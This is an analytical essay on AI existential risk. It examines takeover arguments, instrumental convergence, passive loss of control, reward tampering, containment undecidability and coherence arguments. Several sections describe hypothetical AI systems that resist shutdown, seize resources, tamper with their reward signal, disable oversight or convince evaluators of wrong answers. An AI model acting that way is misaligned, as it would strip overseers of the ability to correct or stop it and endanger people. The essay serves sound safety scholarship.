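# Existential risk from advanced AI without sudden takeover or fixed goals

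## The standard argument and what it assumes

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can become. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised this worry early in the history of computing. In the best-known argument, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, has a badly chosen goal and seizes control of the world to achieve it. Other arguments reach a similar outcome without a seizure of control. In some, people hand decisions over to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. In others, competition spreads the least restrained systems, or many smaller harms leave society too weak to recover. The main disagreement is over whether humans would stay in control if AI systems did what their operators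 wanted.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it could bring Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end, or permanently destroy most of its potential to develop well. Bostrom thinks such a catastrophe would be especially bad because the future would be lost, and he illustrates this with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between the first two, but Parfit saw it between the last two, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and survivors could still make use of that time. Philosophers have not settled the details of the definition. Hilary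 Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys versions that differ over, for instance, whether what is lost is potential or expected value.

Humanity could lose its future without going extinct. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They insist that evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. They are right, because the argument for each outcome is missing a different step.

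Extinction means that no humans are left alive. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People are spread across the world, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill those who survive the collapse of governments, power grids and trade.

In an irreversible collapse, humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation. Bostrom thinks it reasonable to expect that people would eventually rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would never rebuild, not just why rebuilding would take a long time.

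Permanent disempowerment need not look like a disaster. People might be numerous, healthy and rich, yet have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not produce this result, because people constantly delegate while keeping the power to change their minds. The argument must therefore show how they would lose that power for good. Calling the outcome existential also requires a value judgement, either that the future would go badly without human direction or that human direction is part of what would make it good. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which is a wider category than the human species, so a future that AI systems ran well might not count as a catastrophe under it.

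Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation between disasters and endpoints in terms of probability. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let *E* be the arrival of at least one of the three endpoints. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

P(*E* and *C*) is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that, if it happens, it ends in one of the endpoints. P(*E* and not *C*) covers futures in which the catastrophe never happens and people permanently lose control anyway. Counting only catastrophes assumes that P(*E* and not *C*) is zero, a substantial assumption that needs its own defence.

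### The four premises

The standard argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is possible. People can build an AI system that far exceeds them at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and sooner or later someone will.
2. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal, a final goal being something that a system pursues for its own sake.
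3. Instrumental convergence: most final goals give an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with achieving nearly anything.
4. A superintelligent system could overpower humanity.

Therefore a superintelligence with a badly chosen final goal would probably take control from humanity, or destroy humanity, in pursuit of that goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, building on earlier papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could be highly skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. The orthogonality thesis holds even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood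 them, because a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, from the research group AI Impacts, includes a version of the argument with the explicit premise that the goals of such systems may tend to be bad. Bostrom supports this premise briefly, arguing that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

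The argument for instrumental convergence starts with a system whose final goal reaches some way into the future. The system can do more to bring the goal about if it still exists later, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to keep its present goal, since a later version with another goal would work towards something else. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use.

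Bostrom uses the paperclip maximiser to illustrate how the premises combine. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into paperclips or machines for making them. Bostrom does not expect this particular future to happen.

A modest goal may be no safer. A system whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom does limit the thesis, since a system may not find resources worth gathering if it has no easy way to get them or if it faces rivals of similar strength. He concedes that nobody fully understands how other powerful agents would change the reasoning.

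He says much less in that paper about why a superintelligence could win. AI Impacts records one common defence, the "second species" argument: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their cognitive abilities, so a new kind of agent with greater abilities would dominate humans. It also records the replies that insects live almost everywhere without being clever, that calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic but have no power over people, and that humans with conflicting and sometimes bad goals already manage to coordinate. The calculator is a weak comparison for a system that can plan and act across many fields, but the replies show that intelligence leads to power only under certain conditions, which need to be stated.

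### Suddenness, fixed goals and deep learning

Besides these premises, writers often assume that the catastrophe would be a sudden takeover, that the AI has a fixed goal, and that the danger comes from how deep learning produces AI systems.

A sudden takeover is an abrupt seizure of decisive power by one AI system or a coordinated group of them. The standard argument is associated with sudden takeover partly because of Bostrom's description of the pi-calculating system. The system cooperates while cooperation serves its goal, but once it expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". That change is instant, but the four premises leave open how long the system would need to win. An existential risk need not be sudden either. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on Ord's terms, also applies them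 to slow-moving catastrophes, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" AI risks from "accumulative" ones on similar grounds.

A fixed goal is an objective that a system holds consistently across situations and keeps over time. Bostrom partly argues that an advanced AI would have such a goal and partly assumes it. He argues that a system with a final goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, but this assumes the system already has one. He also lists cases in which a system might rewrite its own goals, for example to become a more trustworthy trading partner, or to free up storage taken up by part of a complicated goal that would rarely matter. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, interprets his later work as supposing that designers *could* give a superintelligence stable and overwhelming final goals, with the emphasis on "could".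 That supports a claim about what is possible, but not a forecast about the systems that companies will actually build. Critics have also objected to both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, some on the basis of moral realism and others on the basis of the disorder of human motivation.

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which they first set more or less at random. They run examples through the network, score its outputs, work out how a small change in each number would affect the score, and adjust every number slightly to improve it. After a huge number of repetitions, the network does well at whatever it was scored on, such as predicting the next word of a text or completing a task. The developers chose the data and the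 scoring rule, but they did not write the rules that the finished network follows and cannot simply work them out by looking at the numbers.

An AI system can acquire a bad goal even if no one chose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the score used to train the system imperfectly measures what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one the developers intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

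Bostrom's premises do not depend on any of this. He imagines programmers who engineer a goal system directly, or a digital mind that inherits its motives from a human brain. Deep learning gives a separate reason to expect bad goals. AI Impacts also lists an argument, based on deep learning but with no mention of goals, that systems whose inner mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects. The same page includes the fair objection that such an argument may show that the risk from AI is unusually high for a technology, but does not show how large the risk is.

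None of the three assumptions implies another. A conventionally programmed system with one unchanging objective could outbid people for land and energy over fifty years. A group of AI agents whose aims shift from week to week could agree just long enough to seize a government. One argument on the AI Impacts list, "loss of control via inferiority", can be made without any of the three assumptions. In this argument, AI systems become much more competent than people, so people give them most decisions and humanity loses control of its future. The stated objection is that owning far superior software does not generally disempower anyone. Showing that any takeover would be slow, or that neural networks do not acquire stable goals, would therefore answer only some of these arguments.

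Anyone who drops an assumption still has to replace the explanation it provided. Suddenness explains why nobody corrects the problem in time, a fixed goal explains why the system persists against opposition, and deep learning explains how well-meaning developers end up with a dangerous system. If the catastrophe takes decades, for instance, there must be some other reason why people who can see it happening do not stop it.

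### Alignment and loss of control

Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a system is aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends. By this definition, a system can be aligned to its developer but misaligned to its users. Societal alignment is the degree to which economies, states and cultures produce what people want. An AI system that faithfully helps a company dodge a pollution rule is intent-aligned, but it makes the economy slightly worse at giving people what they want.

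Loss of control also has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), under which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A failure that people fix within a week could meet the panel's definition but would not meet the report's.

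The report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control because they rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. Uuk and colleagues describe how competitive pressure and trust in AI could lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

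The standard argument predicts an active loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A passive loss of control does not require the harmful propensity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can lose control even when no AI system gains it.

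How much intent alignment could help depends on the kind of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with developers is sufficient for control, since a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, and they leave passive loss of control out of their study. Their claim is plausible for one system and one attentive developer. In a passive loss of control, however, every system might remain controllable in this sense while the people responsible no longer understood its decisions well enough to overrule it, or could no longer do so without serious losses.

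## Does the danger depend on deep learning?

An argument about AI risk is architecture-independent if its premises describe what a system can do and leave open how it was built. The four premises of the standard argument meet this condition, but an argument can meet it and still rely on evidence from deep learning. For example, the claim that an advanced AI would probably have bad goals applies to every kind of AI. But someone who believes it only because training shapes goals unreliably would lose that reason if developers found another way to build AI.

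### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing's 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He expected that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did have a method in mind for building them, in which a teacher would train the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

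In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described existing checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people if it acted faster than they could understand what it was doing, because the damage would be done by the time they knew to switch it off. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time must make certain beforehand that they have given the machine the goal they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

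Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He thought that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and most of his paper is about a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning.

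These worries arose decades before deep learning became the leading method in the 2010s. But Turing and Wiener were thinking of machines that learn, and Wiener thought checkers programs were not completely under their makers' control because they learned. The history is therefore weaker evidence about machines that follow only rules people wrote and understood.

### The second-species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, uses the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The comparison is with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do. The short version of the argument, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, goes straight from greater cognitive ability to control, without any premise about what the AI systems want. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first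 principles*, supplies one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people.) Ngo argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
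3. Their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo intends the premises to cover systems built by very different methods, but concedes that many of the supporting arguments would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning. For example, premise 2 rests partly on the claim that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and premise 3 rests partly on developers' poor tools for shaping a trained system's goals.

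Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. Ngo imagines a modern human dropped into the stone age with only modern knowledge, and doubts that this person could take over the world. The visitor could be in only one place at once, could not send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have no infrastructure. An AI system would face fewer of these limits. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone who has trained one can easily run thousands of copies. The copies could work together and develop new technology, which is how humans came to dominate other animals.

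AI Impacts records the objection that humans owe their dominance more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual brainpower. This is probably true, but it does little to weaken the comparison between humans facing advanced AI and gorillas facing humans, because AI systems start with most of what humans have written down and can pass on what they learn by copying it.

A stronger reason for doubt is that people who see their power slipping usually act to keep it. According to Ngo, whether they could keep it depends on how fast AI improves, how well people can see what the systems are planning, how tightly people restrict those systems, and how well governments and companies cooperate. Running AI on secure hardware and allowing it only approved actions would be safer, but Ngo expects a competitive market to put an AI assistant on almost everyone's phone instead. One reader of the chapter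 doubts that humans would be united, since people would recruit AI systems as allies against each other and remove restrictions to win.

Ngo is most confident in premise 1, then 4, 3 and 2, with each conditional on the ones before it. The doubt about premise 2 matters for the analogy because humans came to dominate through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive, and an AI system might not have that drive.

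### Agents that interfere with their own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to derive the bad goal more formally, from the way an agent learns what its goal is. Their idealised agent learns about its goal from observations, such as rewards that people send it. People send a reward to indicate that something about the world is good. But the agent could equally conclude that the good thing was the reward being sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

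In an article for general readers in The Decoder, the researchers imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera films the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every reward so far fits both the distal hypothesis, that the reward depends on the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera for as long as possible, regardless of the state of the world. People might take the paper away, so the agent has a reason to stop them, and it can always use more energy to make its position a little safer. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that a sufficiently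 advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends one by one:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
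3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to interfere with its reward, and 5 and 6 turn the interference into a catastrophe.

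Cohen accepts that some designs break one of the argument's assumptions. An agent that had only seen chessboards would find it simpler to suppose that reward comes from winning than from a memory cell in a computer, which breaks assumption 3. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little time to benefit from an experiment, which breaks assumption 4. Developers already train systems to stay close to human behaviour for other reasons, and this may break assumption 2. Cohen still expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead in the real world. He puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 per cent, using estimates he calls optimistic. Up to 48 points of that come from people stopping the dangerous systems, and only 10 from every such system happening to break an assumption. These estimates are Cohen's own judgements and do not follow from the formal argument.

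Critics of assumption 1 say that a system can earn high rewards without trying to get reward, just as people learn well without devoting their lives to dopamine. Cohen replies that humans also have innate drives, so they are not pure reward learners. He adds that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another would have to work out what produces reward to do well. But the agent could use reward as a clue about how to succeed at something it already wanted. This example therefore shows that a capable agent would learn about its reward, but not that it would try to get reward for its own sake.

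Marcus Hutter also co-wrote a more hopeful paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which proposes designs intended to remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen answers that the paper's remedy for an agent that manipulates its own observations works only if the designers can give the agent an accurate model of the world in advance, which nobody can do for the real world.

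Neural networks do not appear in any of the six assumptions. The argument requires an agent that plans over a long period and infers its goal from signals it could interfere with. It would apply to many systems that do not use deep learning, but not to all deep learning systems.

### The undecidability of containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) base their argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* on the theory of computation. An undecidable problem is a yes-or-no question that no single program can answer correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop on a given input or run for ever.

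Suppose that someone had a program called Harm that could examine any program and input and always report correctly whether running them would harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

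Harm cannot exist, because anyone who had it could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including harmful ones. They define containment as a strategy that blocks the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act, and they conclude that no program can carry out this strategy.

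The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that has to work for all possible programs. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about control, points this out. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet anyone can see that a program that adds two numbers and prints the answer will halt. An engineer who wants a safe system can choose to write a program whose structure makes it possible to prove it safe.

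To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues describe the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how much a very small program can write before it halts. The problem is undecidable in general, and when they wrote, about 40 programs of only five states remained unresolved. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

The definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a controller to allow everything harmless. The theorem does not rule out a controller that blocks every action it cannot prove safe, though such a controller would sometimes block harmless actions. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a similar approach, in which a filter checks the output of any program that is certain to halt and replaces each output it rejects with a safe default.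 They also show how to build an unlimited number of systems from parts and operations with proven properties, so that those properties are proven for each system too. But the filter needs a precise definition of an acceptable output, which they call the main practical difficulty. If the program is an agent that runs in a loop, a filter that checks each step separately may miss harm caused by many steps together.

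Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that some programs can be checked. Engineers do verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would take the state of the world as its input and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. Their theorem does not establish this claim, which is about how useful a checkable system could be. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, though they doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

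Self-modification presents a harder problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. That seems too strong, because this theorem also concerns all possible systems, and some systems that keep changing can still be proved safe. A simple example is a program that alternates between two harmless versions of itself. But a general AI that can rewrite itself freely is very different, and nobody knows how to restrict its rewrites enough to prove it safe without making it less capable.

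Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes part of the argument that containment is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial question about a program's input and output behaviour is undecidable. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a program works internally, since a machine could leak a secret by writing it in memory and erasing it without outputting it. Rice's theorem would then not prove that containment is undecidable, although Fox still suspects that it is.

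The undecidability result depends less on architecture than any of the other arguments. It applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, so it adds little to the case that AI is dangerous. It does rule out a safety checker that always gives the right answer for any AI system.

### Brain-like AI and grown AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in his pair of essays *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the greatest danger may come after language models. He expects researchers eventually to discover a learning method like the human brain's. He thinks it would need much less computing power than today's leading systems and, once it worked at all, very little further research to reach superintelligence.

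The method would also remove what Byrnes sees as a source of safety in language models, which pick up human ways of acting because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. A brain-like system would instead learn by trial and error, choosing plans it expects to bring reward. People learn in a similar way, but Byrnes thinks innate social drives make most of them care about others. Nobody knows how to write those drives as code. If developers reward only good behaviour they can observe, the system may learn that bad behaviour is fine as long as nobody notices.

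The human brain shows that a system of this kind can turn out decent, but that would not help developers who could not reproduce the drives responsible. Byrnes's forecast that brain-like AI will arrive is easier to doubt than his warning that it would be dangerous. Language models have improved greatly since he wrote, and developers now also train them extensively by trial and error, so the contrast he draws between them and brain-like AI has become less sharp. The warning could still be right even if brain-like AI never arrives.

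Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute the danger to the way AI is currently built. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so do not understand the preferences that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, a system could behave well in training and come to want something that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction that everyone would die to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding.

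That limit makes their case depend on architecture in a way that the four premises of the standard argument do not. A method that let developers specify a system's goals or read them reliably would weaken their case. Ngo notes that AI researchers already have an advantage over brain scientists, because they can inspect and change every number in a neural network. So far, that access has not given them a reliable way to tell what a system's goals are. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the 2000s, before deep learning became dominant, so for him the fact that AI systems are grown adds to an older case.

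### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that a different architecture could make advanced AI safe. He set out the design, which he has since called "objective-driven AI", in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system would have a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those results. It would search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers would build guardrails into the cost as terms that the system could not change, so that every plan had to satisfy them. A language model, by contrast, produces text one piece at a time, and its basic design doesn't force it to check a plan against a rule first. LeCun also argues that the human desire to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence itself.

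In a 2023 reply, Byrnes argued that LeCun's design leaves the alignment problem unsolved. Programmers can write a cost for a robot's low battery, but nobody knows how to write one for kindness or honesty. Part of the cost module also learns from experience, so it could learn the wrong thing.

The guardrails also depend on the world model, because they would pass a harmful plan if the model failed to predict the harm. Ngo's discussion of transparency explains why this would be hard to check. People can follow the planning of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, by looking at the moves it considers, because it has an exact model of the game. An agent in the real world would have to plan with compressed, learned representations, which are much harder to interpret. LeCun's system would also be more goal-directed than a language model, because it would keep trying to reduce explicit costs, and so it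 would be closer to the agent in the standard argument.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models. In 2026 he still held that making language models larger would not lead to human-level intelligence. His proposal remains a research programme, and nobody has yet tested its guardrails on a system capable enough for the dispute to matter.

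### What a new architecture would change

A new architecture could make bad goals more or less likely, because different methods fail in different ways. It could also change who can build dangerous AI. If Byrnes is right about brain-like systems, a small team with modest hardware might be able to, and rules that apply only to large data centres would not cover that team. Some safety research would have to start again, since tools for examining the internals of one kind of system may not work on the next.

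Other parts of the problem would remain. People can copy any AI that runs as software, and Wiener's warning applies to any machine that acts faster than people can check it. Developers with a safer design would still have to compete with others who found an unrestricted one cheaper or more capable. A planner with perfect guardrails could take over a company's work and decisions as readily as a language model could, and the people it replaced would lose just as much influence.

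## Does the danger require a fixed goal?

Cohen's reward-seeking agent, Byrnes's brain-like AI and LeCun's planner work differently, but each pursues an objective. Much of the standard argument would fail for an AI that had no objective or kept changing it. How much would fail depends on what "fixed goal" means, and the phrase combines four properties that a system can have separately.

### Four properties of a goal

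A system has a goal if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome. It holds the goal consistently if it ranks outcomes the same way across situations. It keeps the goal over time if it is still pursuing that goal next week or next year. The goal was set before deployment if the system already had it when people began using the system, whether or not the developers intended this.

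The table applies these tests to a thermostat, a chess engine, a person and a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work through a task in many steps.

| | Has a goal | Holds it consistently | Keeps it over time | Had it before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: it reacts to the temperature but predicts nothing | Yes | Until someone turns the dial | Partly: the maker fixes the mechanism, the user picks the temperature |
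| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Mostly | Yes, until someone changes the program | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Usually, during a task | Imperfectly | Often only until the task ends | Partly: training shapes its habits, the user supplies the task |
| Person | Yes, many | No | Some for decades, others for minutes | Genes and upbringing give only a starting point |

The thermostat has one of the most rigid goals in the table and is the least dangerous system there. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) places it at one end of a spectrum. A better thermostat might also control the windows. The system at the far end would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. These systems share the same goal but differ in how many ways of achieving it they can find and are disposed to use.

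A chess engine that searches through possible moves picks them for their effect on the game, so it is goal-directed within very narrow limits. *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) disputes that chess engines have goals, on the grounds that a trained engine gets no reward for winning, does not set traps for weaker opponents and does not look for more games to win. These facts show only that the engine's goal does not extend beyond the board.

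Humans are evidence against the idea that an agent needs consistent preferences to be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* counts humans as goal-directed because they reliably bring about some outcomes, even though their preferences conflict. Many people have seized power despite such conflicts.

### Money pumps and coherence

One reason to expect more consistency from an advanced AI is that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and $3 less, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money.

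This "money pump" is one of a family of coherence arguments in decision theory. They are meant to show that an agent that breaks certain rules of consistency is following a dominated strategy: some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. An agent that obeys the rules behaves as if it gave each outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*), called its utility, and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

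EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*).

People often break the rules. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.11 *U*($1m) to be greater than 0.10 *U*($5m) + 0.01 *U*($0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

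Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. He reasons that if people could spot an inconsistency that made a superintelligence less effective, the superintelligence could spot it too and would have reason to remove it, so people should expect the system to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many writers consider such a system dangerous because, for most goals, almost any extra resource would raise expected utility a little.

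Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a superintelligence would look like a maximiser but denies that this is informative. His essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) takes any system whatever and defines

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise,

where a history is everything that has happened so far. Whatever the system does maximises this function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Even the victim of the money pump might value the round trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares it to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and whom the airline has not cheated.

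Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this is a fact about what people build and cannot be derived from a theorem about consistent preferences. Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), judged Shah broadly right but later lost confidence in two definitions he had used. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts the logic but holds that a system will seem goal-directed if it is *useful* to model it as a maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test because its utility function is only a list of its twitches and would not help predict the next one.

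Grace objects that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, but the important question is which behaviour coherence makes more likely. Suppose an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently each time, then the assistant, its developers and its owner all have a reason to change it. The change would most likely make its existing aims more consistent, so it would stop working against itself and pursue them more effectively.

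Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can also fail. Grace describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, but its preferences remain as inconsistent as before. An agent can also avoid a money pump more simply than by repairing its preferences, by remembering the last round and refusing the next offer.

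Shah's point means that coherence alone doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous. Grace's weaker argument still works, but only for a system that already has something like preferences. Similarly, the philosopher Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that asking what goals, if any, an advanced AI would develop is sometimes more useful than refining the formal model of how it decides. Developers train AI systems on whether they complete tasks, which is a better reason than any theorem to expect the systems to care about outcomes.

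A coherent AI system need not care only about outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover a system's actions as well as their results. A trading system could value profit, assign negative value to lying for it, and still be coherent. The hard part is training a system to have such a preference and to keep it when lying would increase profit.

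### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Even if an advanced AI began with a dangerous goal, it might reconsider that goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

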